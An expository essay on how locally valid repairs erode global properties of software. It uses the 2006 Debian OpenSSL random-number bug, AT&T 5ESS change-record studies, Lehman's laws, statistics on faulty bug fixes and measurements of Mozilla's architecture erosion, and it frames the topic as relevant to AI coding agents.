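# How local repairs erode the global properties of software and organisations, and what this means for AI coding agents

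## Local changes and global properties, shown by Debian's key generator

People who maintain a large system, such as a program, an airline's fleet or a company, mostly change it one piece at a time. After each repair, they check the piece they changed, for example whether the function returns the right answer or the new part fits. But security, response time and the ability to contain a failure are properties of the whole system, and a long run of repairs can weaken them even if every repair passes its checks.

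Several fields study this. Software engineers write about technical debt (shortcuts that save work now but make later changes take more work) and architecture erosion (a growing gap between the structure a program should have and the one it has). Accident researchers write about drift, in which an organisation moves towards failure by small steps that each look reasonable, and normal accidents, in which failures in a complex and tightly connected system combine unexpectedly. The subject matters more now that coding agents (AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps) make a great many small edits.

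A two-line repair from 2006 is a good first example because it fits on a page and the people involved left a nearly complete record.

### The repair and its effect

Debian is a version of the Linux operating system whose volunteers package thousands of programs that other people write, including OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. On 13 May 2008, Weimer (2008) warned users in Debian's security advisory DSA-1571, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, that attackers might be able to guess their cryptographic keys. The fault, catalogued as CVE-2008-0166, came from a change that Debian had made to its own copy of the library. The first faulty version dated from 17 September 2006.

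A key protects data only as long as nobody can guess it, so a program that makes keys needs unpredictable numbers. In OpenSSL, the function RAND_add mixes bytes into a store called the entropy pool (entropy is a measure of unpredictability). The most important bytes come from the operating system's random source. The function RAND_bytes draws numbers from the pool when a program needs a key. Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that OpenSSL's programmers also let both functions mix in memory that the program had not yet written to. They thought the leftover contents might add a little unpredictability and could do no harm.

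That habit set off warnings. Valgrind, a tool that watches a program run and reports suspicious uses of memory, treats a use of unwritten memory as a probable mistake, which it usually is. Programmers whose own software relied on OpenSSL therefore got floods of warnings about code that was not theirs. Richard Kettlewell asked Debian to stop them on 19 April 2006, in a bug report that Debian closed the next month (Debian's *marked as done (valgrind-clean the RNG)*, 2006). Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, traced the warnings to an instruction that occurred twice in one file:

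```
in RAND_add:     MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

in RAND_bytes:   #ifndef PURIFY
                 MD_Update(&m,buf,j); /* purify complains */
                 #endif
```

MD_Update mixes data into the random pool. In RAND_bytes, it mixes in whatever is in the caller's uninitialised buffer. This adds little randomness, and OpenSSL already had a switch to turn it off (PURIFY, named after a commercial tool similar to Valgrind). In RAND_add, the same call mixes in everything, including the good random bytes from the operating system. Edge (2008) wrote in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that removing the line from RAND_bytes might reduce the entropy marginally, while removing it from RAND_add in effect stops any entropy from reaching the pool.

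Roeckx did not know this, and said so. In a message to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list on 1 May 2006, which Klimov (2008) quotes in *The perils of security tools*, he proposed commenting out both lines but admitted, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). Someone with an openssl.org address replied that unwritten memory held little entropy and added, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Someone outside the project replied that they had built OpenSSL with the PURIFY switch on, which disables only the line in RAND_bytes, and had then debugged an application without a single warning about OpenSSL. Disabling that line was harmless and, for that application at least, sufficient, but Roeckx removed both lines.

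Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) calculated in *When Private Keys are Public* how much unpredictability remained after the edit. RAND_add now mixed in only the length of each block of bytes, not its contents, and the pool started as all zeros. The output therefore depended on the order of the calls, which the program largely fixes, and on the process ID, a number that Linux gives to every running program and that RAND_bytes mixes in. Linux then had 32,768 process IDs by default. Three types of machine and three states of a small file in the user's home directory also affected the result, which makes 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys of each size, or about 18 bits of unpredictability. An attacker could generate the whole list in hours or days and then look up the private key for any public key on it. Giving the program a file of random data did not help, because nothing random could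 get into the pool, as Roeckx (2008) explained in *bad debian openssl and -rand option*.

Every one of these keys encrypted, decrypted and signed correctly. OpenSSL came with regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. According to Debian's changelog, since 15 May 2006 the package had built only if those tests passed. The faulty version passed them and was released to users. The changelog lists the edit twelfth of fourteen items, between a note about disabled ciphers and the addition of an FAQ.

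### Local changes and what they can damage

A *local change* is an edit, repair or adjustment to one part of a system, judged by its effect on that part. Roeckx changed two lines of one file and judged the result by whether the warnings stopped. A local change is *locally valid* if it passes all the checks that people apply to it in practice, such as tests, review or an approval procedure. Those checks can miss even a repair that does nothing. Debian marked the bug as fixed in May 2006, although Roeckx had edited a copy of the file that the build did not compile, as Kinkhorst (2008) points out in *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1*. The damage began four months later, when Roeckx put the file in the right place.

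Better local checks might have caught the error. Jean-Yves Lefort, whose complaint Perrier (2008) quotes in *something obvious*, noticed that after the edit RAND_add did nothing with the data it received except move a pointer past it. A function for adding data that ignores the data looks wrong even to a reader who knows no cryptography. Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team, in *The perils of security tools*, blamed Debian for patching the code locally instead of sending the patch to its authors, and offered the rule "never fix a bug you don't understand". That is a little hard on Debian, given the reply from the openssl.org address, although the reply may have concerned a version for debugging only. (A reader put this to Cox, who agreed that one could read the exchange that way.)

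Cox thought that an OpenSSL developer who saw the file before and after the edit, side by side, would probably have found the mistake. *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008) gives some reason to doubt this. Hudson had handled vulnerability reports for a line of security software, and he read the patch after the announcement, knowing that it contained a serious flaw. He still missed the problem on first reading, because the patch showed two identical lines and little of the functions around them.

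A *global property* belongs to a whole system and not to any single part alone. In this case, the property was that nobody could guess the keys that Debian machines generated. It depended on the operating system's random source, the pool, both functions and the way each program called them.

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold before and after every change. OpenSSL keeps a running estimate of the entropy in its pool, and RAND_bytes returns an error if the estimate is too low. This check relies on the invariant that the estimate never exceeds the true amount. Cox notes that after the two-line edit, RAND_add still raised the estimate but added nothing to the pool, so RAND_bytes no longer returned an error when the pool had too little entropy.

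The *margin* is the distance between how a system now runs and the point at which it fails. For a key, that is roughly the gap between the number of guesses an attacker needs and the number they can make. Debian lost nearly all of it in one step, but the process ID still made the keys vary just enough to hide the loss. Cox argues that if every machine had produced the same key, people would probably have noticed long before the fault got into a stable release.

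*Coupling* is the degree to which a change or failure in one part affects others. Edge pointed out that Debian's flaw also exposed servers running other versions of Linux, because users had copied their public keys to them and each weak key let an attacker into an account there. The problem was worse for keys used with DSA, a signature method that needs a fresh secret number for each signature. Weimer advised users to treat any DSA key as compromised if they had ever signed with it on an affected machine, even if they had made it elsewhere.

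Correcting the library did not replace the weak keys already in use. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys; 30% of these still had them almost six months later. In 2024 Hanno Böck examined 355,055 published keys for signing email and found that 855 came from the Debian fault (Böck, *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, 2024).

### When checks on the parts are enough

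It would be wrong to conclude that local checks are worthless. Suppose that a system has n parts, that C₁ to Cₙ are the checks on them, and that G is the global property. Local checks are enough if

C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ together imply G.

In that case anyone can change part i without examining the whole, and G still holds as long as Cᵢ and the checks on the other parts still pass. This remains true after any number of changes, since each one starts and ends with all the checks passing.

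Suppose a web service must answer within 200 milliseconds, and each request goes through ten programs in turn. If every program has a limit of 20 ms and its team enforces it, the total cannot exceed 200 ms, however often the teams rewrite their code. Access control can work the same way. If the system checks every operation against the rights of the person who requested it, nobody exceeds their rights, and a programmer can add a thousand new operations without changing that, as long as each one is checked.

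In both examples, somebody ensured the global property in advance by choosing limits that add up or a rule that covers every case. Where nobody has done this, the implication can fail for at least four reasons.

The simplest reason is that nobody wrote the property down. OpenSSL's programmers evidently knew that their functions might receive unwritten memory, according to Edge, but left this undocumented "for others to trip over later". The source also didn't indicate that one of two identical lines added nearly all the entropy. A later patch (Debian, 2010) shows a comment explaining the line in RAND_bytes, and by then Debian was disabling only that line. Once somebody has noticed such a gap, it takes little work to close it with a comment or a test.

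Interaction between parts is harder to deal with, because each part may be correct by its own description. When a program splits into two child processes, each child begins with a copy of the parent's entropy pool, and OpenSSL mixes in the process ID so that the children will produce different numbers. Linux reuses process IDs once the processes that held them have ended. Both rules are sensible, but in 2013 a Debian user reported two children that had the same process ID and produced identical "random" numbers (*Valgrind patch leftovers*). He got different numbers when he rebuilt the library with the line in RAND_bytes restored. He was told that the line had only added leftover memory, which might or might not contain entropy, and that clearing the buffer first would probably bring the identical numbers back. The weakness therefore came from how OpenSSL and Linux interacted, and a line of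 doubtful value had been hiding it. No general method existed for such cases in 2014, when CPS-VO's *Verifcation of Hyperproperties* described the construction of secure systems from components with known security properties as "an important and unsolved problem".

### Properties of many runs

A test usually runs a program once and checks what happens. Such a test cannot check properties that concern many runs together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this precise. It represents one run as a *trace*, the sequence of states that the system goes through, and the system as the set T of all the traces it can produce. A *trace property* P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, meaning that each run is acceptable by itself. "Never write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, so one bad run is enough to show that the system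 violates it.

A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of traces, and a system with trace set T satisfies H if T ∈ H. For example, the rule that the mean response time within each run must be below one second is a trace property, but the same rule for the mean over all runs is not, because whether a slow run is tolerable depends on how fast the other runs were.

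Key generation, like the mean over all runs, has to be judged across many runs together. A sound generator could have produced any single key on Debian's list. The problem was that other machines produced the same keys. So any test that examines one key at a time and always passes a sound generator will also pass the broken one.

Clarkson and Schneider explain the general pattern through refinement. One system refines another if it can do only things the other could also do. Refinement never breaks a trace property, since removing runs from an acceptable set leaves only acceptable runs, but it can break a hyperproperty. In their example, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three, so an observer learns nothing certain from the output. A refinement that always outputs the secret bit reveals it, even though the original program could have produced the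 same output. Debian's edit was also a refinement in terms of the keys produced, because it removed nearly all the possible keys and introduced no new ones.

Cox wrote that the broken generator would have passed any single-process randomness test he could imagine, and that he could not think of a plausible test that would have found the fault. In hindsight, a tester could have found it by forcing the process ID to a fixed value, making two keys and comparing them. With process IDs drawn at random from 32,768, a tester would need about 213 keys for an even chance of a duplicate. Running the program a few hundred times in a row would have produced no duplicates, because Linux assigns process IDs in sequence and each run would have had a new one.

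The people who noticed the fault were comparing runs, mostly without meaning to. Luciano Bello, whom the advisory credits with the discovery, needed many prime numbers and was surprised to see repeats, according to a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article. Ryan Finnie had seen the symptom a year earlier, as he recounts in *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024). He ran servers for a marketing company and set up each one with the same script. In 2007 he noticed that more than half of the new ones had the same SSH host key, which a server uses to prove its identity to people logging in. He could not reproduce the problem, because looking around the machine first, or adding debugging to the script, started a few extra processes. These changed the key generator's process ID and therefore the key. Finnie replaced the duplicate keys and did not report them.

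### Small losses and rare losses

The last way the implication can fail is that each change uses up a little of a margin that all changes share. Suppose the web service with the 200 ms limit now answers in 140 ms, which leaves a margin of 60 ms. Instead of setting fixed limits for its parts, engineers time the service before and after each change and reject any change that makes it noticeably slower. Their measurement has an error of 1 ms, so if each change adds 0.3 ms, they detect no slowdown and accept every change. After 200 changes, the service is 60 ms slower and the margin is gone. The engineers can't trace the problem to one faulty change, because all 200 contributed equally.

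The engineers compare each version only with the last one, so the software can pass every check and still exceed 200 ms. If they had compared each version with the original, the slowdown would have exceeded the measurement error at the fourth change, when it reached 1.2 ms. Repeating the measurement also helps, because if the error is random, the average of 100 timings has an error of about 0.1 ms, small enough to reveal a slowdown of 0.3 ms. But an engineer who sees that slowdown may well approve it.

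This sum assumes that the delays add. Work that runs in parallel with something slower may add nothing to the total. In a tightly coupled system, increases in work can multiply. If one change triples the number of calls to a database and another triples the number of queries in each call, the database runs nine times as many queries. The sum also assumes that every change adds delay. If each were equally likely to add or remove 0.3 ms, the typical result after 200 changes would be a shift of only about 4 ms.

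Debian's repair caused a different kind of loss, in which nearly every edit is harmless and a single one destroys the property. Suppose that each edit preserves some property with probability 0.995, independently of the others, and that nobody restores the property once it is lost. The chance that it survives n edits is then 0.995ⁿ, which is 61% after 100 edits, about 50% after 138 and 8% after 500. For the property to have a 90% chance of surviving 500 edits, only about one edit in 4,700 could be damaging. A reviewer looking at individual edits would have great difficulty telling that rate from one in 200.

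Independence means that the risk of each edit is the same whatever the earlier edits did and whichever system it is in. Real risks are rarely like that, and the difference can greatly change how many systems keep the property. Suppose edits break the property 5% of the time in one system out of ten and never in the rest. The average risk per edit starts at the same 0.5%, but 90% of the systems keep the property. If each edit instead makes the next a little riskier, so that the risk climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over the 500 edits, fewer than 1% of the systems keep it.

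Repair affects the result as much as either of these factors. If a broken system has a 5% chance of recovering the property at each further edit, the share of intact systems settles at about 91%. How quickly people repair a loss depends on how quickly they can detect it. Detecting Debian's fault meant comparing keys from different machines, and the faulty version circulated for almost twenty months.

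## AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch: what change records show about repairs

Programmers suspected that repairs do hidden damage long before anyone had enough records to check. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the design of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another. He reasoned that a defect appears as a local failure but often has effects across the whole system. A programmer who makes the smallest possible repair corrects the visible failure and overlooks the effects elsewhere, especially in code that someone else wrote.

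### OS/360 and Lehman's laws

Some early data came from OS/360 itself. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, used figures from 21 of its releases. The system grew by about 200 modules (units of code) per release, and programmers had to handle a growing share of them each time. Belady and Lehman fitted that share with the formula

C = 0.14 + 0.0012R²

where R is the release's number in the sequence. This gives 26% of the modules at release 10 and 67% at release 21. They took the share as a measure of complexity but called it inadequate, since it doesn't separate the state of the code from the kind of work. An ambitious new feature can touch many modules even in a well-built system.

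The share was also higher when the team worked faster. Belady and Lehman thought hurried programmers were removing the symptoms of faults instead of the causes, and people who had worked on the project agreed. The statistics are weaker evidence than the testimony, because the measures of share and speed both use the same count of modules.

Lehman turned these observations into "laws of software evolution", which he revised until 1996. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces the changes in wording. In the final version, the law of increasing complexity holds that a program becomes more complex and harder to develop as people change it, unless they work to maintain or reduce its complexity. The law of declining quality holds that a program's quality will appear to decline unless people rigorously adapt it to changes in its environment.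 Both laws apply only to programs that serve some human activity and whose requirements change with the world.

Quality in this sense can decline even in a program that nobody changes, so the law of declining quality is not mainly about repairs. The complexity law is, but its "unless" clause makes it hard to refute, because whenever complexity doesn't rise, a defender can say that somebody must have worked to keep it down.

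### Fifteen years of changes to one system

The 5ESS is a telephone exchange developed by AT&T and taken over by its successor Lucent. Its programmers recorded their edits in a database, which let researchers study more than fifteen years of changes. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) describes a system with about 100 million lines of source code, as many again in supporting files, and more than 10,000 developers over its life. The paper's measurements come from one of the system's 50 or so subsystems, which had about 100 modules (here, directories of related files), 2,500 files and 130,000 recorded edits, grouped into about 27,000 modification requests. Developers checked each finished request without building the whole system, and inspections and system tests followed.

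Eick and colleagues call code *decayed* if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Code can be correct and still be decayed. Nobody can observe how hard a change should have been, so they looked for symptoms of decay.

One symptom is that changes spread, whereas in well-divided code most changes stay in one place. The share of requests that touched more than one file fell to a low of under 2% in 1989, then rose to more than 5% in 1996. Eick and colleagues accept that the subsystem's growth may explain some of the rise. One of the organisations working on the switch had also stopped assigning each developer a set of modules and begun assigning each a feature, to be built wherever the code needed changing. That switch to features alone could have increased the number of files per request.

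The researchers checked whether the boundaries between modules were failing by drawing maps that placed two modules close together if developers had often changed both for the same request. The map for changes up to the end of 1988 had two clear clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. The distance between the clusters was 6.4 times their typical spread. The ratio was 3.8 a year later and 3.6 in 1996, by which time no separate clusters were visible. The designers had meant some modules to be independent, but unforeseen features may have ended that independence. For example, the original design assumed that a subscriber's phone stayed in one place, which is false for mobile phones.

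Almost all of that fall came in 1989, when the share of multi-file requests was at its lowest. This looks more like an abrupt change than a slow erosion. But each map also included all the earlier changes, which would tend to hide later movement.

The third symptom was faults. In a fuller study of the same system, Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, predicted how many faults each module would have over two years. In their best model, the number is proportional to a sum over the module's past changes:

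sum of e^(−0.75 × age in years) × log(lines added and deleted)

Large, recent changes add most to the predicted number of faults. A change counts for about 47% as much after one year and 5% after four. Once the model included this history, adding the module's size or complexity did not improve the prediction. This is good evidence that changes introduce faults but much weaker evidence that faults accumulate, because under this model the number of faults in a module that changes at a steady rate levels off within a few years.

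The spread of changes did not clearly do harm either. Modules that programmers had changed together with many others had no more faults than the rest of their history predicted. Eick and colleagues suspect that size hides the effect, since changes that span more files also tend to be larger. They found that features touching more files took more hours to build, but they had effort data for only 54 features, and their formula explained 38% of the variation.

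They concluded that the code had decayed but that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking". This did not surprise them, because the product was successful and still gaining features. A study of one successful system can't show how often decay makes systems impossible to change, and they had only anecdotes about systems where that had happened.

### How often a repair goes wrong

*Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (Purushothaman and Perry, 2005) examined another 5ESS subsystem, with nearly 2 million lines of code, because a software expert had claimed that half of all one-line changes are wrong. It found that a one-line change had a less than 4% chance of introducing a fault, but that nearly 40% of the changes programmers made to fix faults led to further faults.

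Size matters a good deal. In the conference version, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, the error rate was about 2% for inserting one line, nearly 5% for modifying one, and nearly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines. The authors found no credible sign that deleting fewer than ten lines caused faults. (Debian's maintainer, who disabled two lines, was unlucky by this standard.)

These rates depend on the method used to identify errors, which counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. This method misses damage that nobody has found and damage that somebody repaired elsewhere in the code, which is likely when a local change harms a global property. It can also blame a change for an older fault in the same lines. The 40% figure comes from a chart that covers only files in which someone changed the same lines again, so the share among all repairs is probably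 lower.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of fixes to bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks run, the figure was 39%. Programmers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes, but we would need the same figure for correct fixes to tell whether unfamiliarity was the cause.

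*VeriFix* (2025) cites older studies in which nearly 70% of first attempts to fix concurrency bugs were faulty. The main reason it gives is that developers typically test a patch only with the inputs that exposed the original bug, not with other inputs or orders of execution. A patch can be locally valid but still fail, or cause a new fault such as a deadlock, in which tasks wait for each other forever.

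### What faulty repairs cost

Suppose that a program has N faults, and that each repair removes one fault but creates a new one with probability q. The first N repairs create qN new faults on average, repairing those creates q²N, and so on. The expected number of repairs is

N + qN + q²N + … = N/(1 − q)

which is 1.25N at q = 0.2 and 2N at q = 0.5. A repair that simply fails has the same effect on the sum as one that swaps an old fault for a new one, because the number of faults stays the same. The table applies this to 600 faults. Its lowest rate comes from Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement whom the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes. Jones estimated that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured applications.

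| q | Basis for the rate | Repairs needed for 600 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Jones, repairs in general | 645 |
| 0.20 | Jones, poorly structured applications; Brooks, low end | 750 |
| 0.40 | Purushothaman and Perry, fault repairs | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | Brooks, high end | 1,200 |

If q, the chance that a repair introduces a new fault, stays constant, the team can still finish. Even at q = 0.5, the work only doubles. Long series of new faults are also rare. At q = 0.2, about one repair in 125 would lead to three new faults in a row. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases in which the fix for one regression causes another.

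The result is very different if each repair also makes the next one riskier. Suppose q starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 with every 100 repairs. After n repairs, the team has reduced the number of faults by about

0.8n − 0.00025n²

Clearing 600 faults now takes 1,200 repairs instead of 750. Clearing 700 is impossible, because the number remaining only falls to about 60. It gets there after 1,600 repairs, when q reaches 1 and each repair creates as many faults as it removes. If a repair can create several faults, q can rise above 1, and the number of faults then starts to grow again.

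Restructuring the code can prevent this if it lowers q. Suppose the team with 600 faults stops after 600 repairs, with 210 faults left, and restores q to 0.2. It then needs about 290 more repairs, or 890 in all. The restructuring saves work overall if it takes less effort than about 310 repairs. Belady and Lehman thought managers would find such work hard to encourage because it brings no direct short-term benefit. In their simulations, managers neglected it until progress slowed, attended to it for a while and then relaxed again, and complexity rose in the long run.

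They also showed how repairs could limit a program's size. Suppose that a team works h hours in each period, that each module gives rise to d errors in that time, and that each error takes t hours to repair. If the average repair creates q new errors, and other work creates errors at the same rate per hour, growth stops at

h(1 − q)/(dt) modules

because repairs then take up all the hours. More staff can raise this limit. If the extra staff later leave, the program may be too large for those who remain, and errors accumulate.

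The claim that q rises as structure decays is the weak point of this argument. Jones's two rates are consistent with it, but they come from different applications, and some applications may be both badly structured and hard to repair because of what they do. The 5ESS fault model can't test the claim, because it assumes that a change of a given size and age adds the same risk in every module. A direct test would track the error rate of similar repairs in one system over many years, which none of these studies did.

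### Linux and other tests of the laws

If each change makes the next one harder, a large program should grow more and more slowly. Godfrey and Tu (2000), in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, expected to find this in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because volunteers developed it with little central planning. They measured 96 versions released from 1994 to January 2000 and found that growth had sped up. The size of the development versions, excluding comments and blank lines, closely followed

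Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

where X is the number of days since version 1.0. The kernel was therefore gaining about 250 lines a day at first and more than 1,100 a day by the end.

This is hard to reconcile with a general law that growth slows, but it is weaker evidence about whether repairs do damage. Hundreds of people had contributed by 2000, and total growth can rise even if each person's work gets harder. Also, almost all the largest files were drivers, which operate particular hardware devices. A programmer can usually add a driver without changing the others, so the kernel could gain a lot of code without much more coupling.

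According to Herraiz and colleagues, Israeli and Feitelson found in 2010 that Linux followed most of Lehman's laws but contradicted those on complexity and quality. The average number of paths through a function was falling, and an index of maintainability was improving. The average fell because programmers had added many small functions, so the lower average doesn't show whether the old functions became simpler or how the functions depended on each other.

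Deterioration may also depend on how people work. Herraiz and colleagues report that Pirzada compared three families of Unix in 1988 and found that the commercial family's growth slowed, as Lehman had predicted, but the research and academic versions grew rapidly. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the deterioration, an explanation that fits Belady and Lehman's view of hurried repairs.

Xie, Chen and Neamtiu (2009) tested the laws on 653 releases of seven open-source programs. They confirmed several, but whether the others held depended on how one defined the quantities. For the complexity law, counting the paths inside each function and measuring the connections between files could easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same program.

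## Mozilla's browser code: architecture erosion and technical debt

The connections between files describe a whole program, so they come closer than the number of paths inside one function to what a long run of local repairs might damage. The Mozilla web browser is a useful case because researchers measured its connections before and after its developers set out to reduce them.

A program's *architecture* is its division into parts and the rules for which parts may depend on which. In 1998 Netscape, facing heavy competition from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, released its browser's source code under the name Mozilla. Later that year, developers redesigned the code to make it more modular, so that people could change one part without knowing much about the others. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared the code's structure before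 and after the redesign, and compared both versions with Linux.

### How far a change can spread

They used a *dependency matrix*, a square table with one row and one column for each source file. A cell contains a 1 if the row's file uses something in the column's file, for example by calling one of its functions. The matrix shows only direct dependencies. If A calls B and B calls C, a change to C can break A even though A's row has no 1 under C.

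Multiplying the matrix M by itself reveals the indirect links. M² has a non-zero entry wherever one file reaches another in two steps, M³ wherever it does so in three, and so on. A second table then has a 1 wherever any of these matrices has a non-zero entry, and each file counts as reaching itself. The share of 1s in that table is the *propagation cost*:

propagation cost = (pairs in which the first file can reach the second) / n²

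where n is the number of files. Suppose a program has six modules in two chains, with A calling B and B calling C, and D calling E and E calling F. One developer then adds a call from C to D, and another adds one from F to A.

```
two chains          after C calls D     after F calls A

   A B C D E F         A B C D E F         A B C D E F
A  1 1 1 . . .      A  1 1 1 1 1 1      A  1 1 1 1 1 1
B  . 1 1 . . .      B  . 1 1 1 1 1      B  1 1 1 1 1 1
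C  . . 1 . . .      C  . . 1 1 1 1      C  1 1 1 1 1 1
D  . . . 1 1 1      D  . . . 1 1 1      D  1 1 1 1 1 1
E  . . . . 1 1      E  . . . . 1 1      E  1 1 1 1 1 1
F  . . . . . 1      F  . . . . . 1      F  1 1 1 1 1 1

12/36 = 33%         21/36 = 58%         36/36 = 100%
```

Each new call may take only one line, and the code may still pass every test, because tests check what the modules return and C may return the right answer with D's help. But the first call adds nine pairs to the table and the second adds fifteen. A call from A to C would have added none, since A already reaches C through B. A reviewer who sees only the new line can't tell how many pairs it adds.

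Propagation cost counts every possible effect of a change, whether or not it occurs. Most changes to F will never disturb A, because F still works the way E needs it to. The measure also leaves out anything that isn't a dependency between files. For example, the two child processes using OpenSSL produced identical "random" numbers partly because Linux reuses process IDs, which a table of OpenSSL's own files would not show.

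### Mozilla before and after the redesign

The first public Mozilla code had a propagation cost of about 17%. After the redesign, at the end of 1998, it was under 3%. MacCormack and colleagues found Linux more modular than the first Mozilla code but less modular than the redesigned version.

The comparison with Linux is hard to interpret. "Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs" cautiously suggests that different ways of organising the work go with different structures. Scattered volunteers may need parts that they can change without consulting each other, while a company's staff can manage without such parts. But a browser and an operating system kernel also do different jobs, and a large share of the kernel consists of drivers that depend little on one another.

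Because the comparison begins with the public release in 1998, it is also unclear whether the code had eroded by then or had been tangled from the start. The developers evidently thought it had eroded. *Design Erosion* (van Gurp and Bosch, 2002) reports that they worked on the code for half a year, decided it was beyond repair and started from scratch. More than two years later they were still working on the new version and had already replaced some of its code, including the component that stores recently visited pages.

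If much of the improvement came from discarding old code, the case shows that a team can replace a tangled design with a better one, but it is weaker evidence that a team can untangle existing code without replacing it.

Mozilla's later browser, Firefox, provides a longer record. Almossawi (2013), in *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, measured 23 releases and found that propagation cost rose from 4.02% in version 1.0 to 24.24% in version 5.0. No later release up to version 20.0 exceeded that. (Almossawi used a different tool, so one can't set the 4.02% directly beside the figure for 1998.)

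Two other measures moved the opposite way for much of that time. The number of paths per thousand lines of code fell by about 1% per release. Direct dependencies per pair of files rose until version 3.5, then fell to about half their peak. Anyone judging the files one at a time would have seen steady improvement, even though a change to a randomly chosen file could affect, on average across all the releases, about 10 others directly and more than 2,300 indirectly.

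A few links between large groups of files may be enough to produce such a result, as in the six-module example. The share of files in a highly interconnected core rose suddenly with version 3.5, from an average of 10% in earlier versions to an average of 24% from then on. Almossawi did not find the cause, but noted that the rise came just after the only release that was in development for two years.

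Almossawi attributes the steadier propagation cost to Mozilla's six-week release cycle, which began with version 5.0. That is possible, but a before-and-after comparison within one program can't separate the effect of the new schedule from the effects of other changes. The figures also don't show that Firefox suffered. Almossawi considered its structure satisfactory on the whole, and had too few observations to test whether releases with tangled code had more defects.

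### Why sensible decisions can erode a design

Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, named two ways in which a program becomes brittle as it changes. *Architectural erosion* comes from violating the architecture, which they compare to removing load-bearing walls from a building. *Architectural drift* comes from insensitivity to it. Programmers lose sight of the design, and its form becomes so obscure that the next person violates it more easily. (Accident researchers use "drift" more broadly, for the practice of a whole organisation.)

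Perry and Wolf wanted a program's architects to record which features were load-bearing and which were decoration. Debian removed two identical lines from OpenSSL, of which one was load-bearing and the other was decoration.

In *Software Aging* (1994), David Parnas also stressed the damage done by people who change a program without understanding it. He recommended designing for change, better documentation and design reviews. All of this assumes that erosion begins with somebody's mistake, but Van Gurp and Bosch argue that it can happen without one.

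To show how, they wrote a small simulator of a cash machine and revised it repeatedly, each time aiming for a design close to the best for the requirements so far. The first version simulated one machine, which took its input from the command line. Each of the twelve stages of a transaction, such as checking the PIN, was a separate object in the program.

The second version had to create many simulators with little overhead, so all the simulators shared one set of twelve objects, which could no longer hold data belonging to a particular machine. The command line had been a reasonable choice for one machine but was now a problem because several machines would have to share it.

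The third version therefore gave each machine its own window. Van Gurp and Bosch preserved the old code by feeding it text from the windows as if it came from a command line. This worked, but it bypassed the usual Java structure for separating display from data, which could make the simulator harder to connect to other systems. The fourth version had to rearrange the stages while running, for instance to skip the receipt when the paper ran out.

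Each decision suited what they knew at the time, but later decisions depended on it, so changing one meant reconsidering several. A team can keep as much of the old system as possible at each step, which takes little work but limits what it can do later, or redesign everything for the new requirements, which usually takes too much work. Van Gurp and Bosch regard these as two ends of a range and conclude that, with current methods, erosion is inevitable.

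A toy program that its authors wrote to illustrate an argument can't establish that, but it does show a mechanism, and their industrial examples suggest that the same mechanism occurs in industrial software. Axis, a Swedish maker of network devices, spent two years building a new architecture while maintaining the old one, used it successfully for a few years and then began to replace it. Version 2.4 of the Linux kernel took nearly two years, partly because much of version 2.2 needed restructuring. So the rapid growth of Linux in those years does not mean that its structure stayed sound without deliberate work.

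### What researchers and developers blame

Li, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding software architecture erosion*, reviewed 73 studies published between 2006 and 2019. They define erosion as a gap between the implemented architecture and the intended one, or as growing resistance to change. By "intended" they mean the architecture people want now, not the one in the original documents. This definition covers the cash machine, where the requirements changed and the code did not keep up.

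Symptoms of architecture erosion include circular dependencies, broken design rules, high defect rates and small changes that force many others. Erosion can have an "incubation period", in which a program still performs well although its structure has already deteriorated, so performance tests would not reveal the erosion.

Architecture violations are the most common of the 13 causes of erosion in the review, appearing in 18 studies, but this is close to circular because violation is part of the definition of erosion. The 17 studies that attribute erosion to the way a system evolved are more informative. Even seemingly harmless bug fixes can have effects across the architecture. Thirteen studies cite technical debt, mostly taken on under deadline pressure. Eleven cite lost knowledge, which occurs when nobody writes down the reasons for a decision or the people who knew them leave.

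Only 13 of the 73 studies had an author from industry, so developers' own accounts are useful. In *Understanding Architecture Erosion*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2021) analysed 80 online forum discussions and questioned 13 of the participants. The most common cause of erosion they found was inappropriate changes to the architecture, with 22 mentions, followed by defects in the original design with 15. Poor management came third with 13, ahead of technical debt. In total, technical causes came up 63 times and non-technical ones 49 times.

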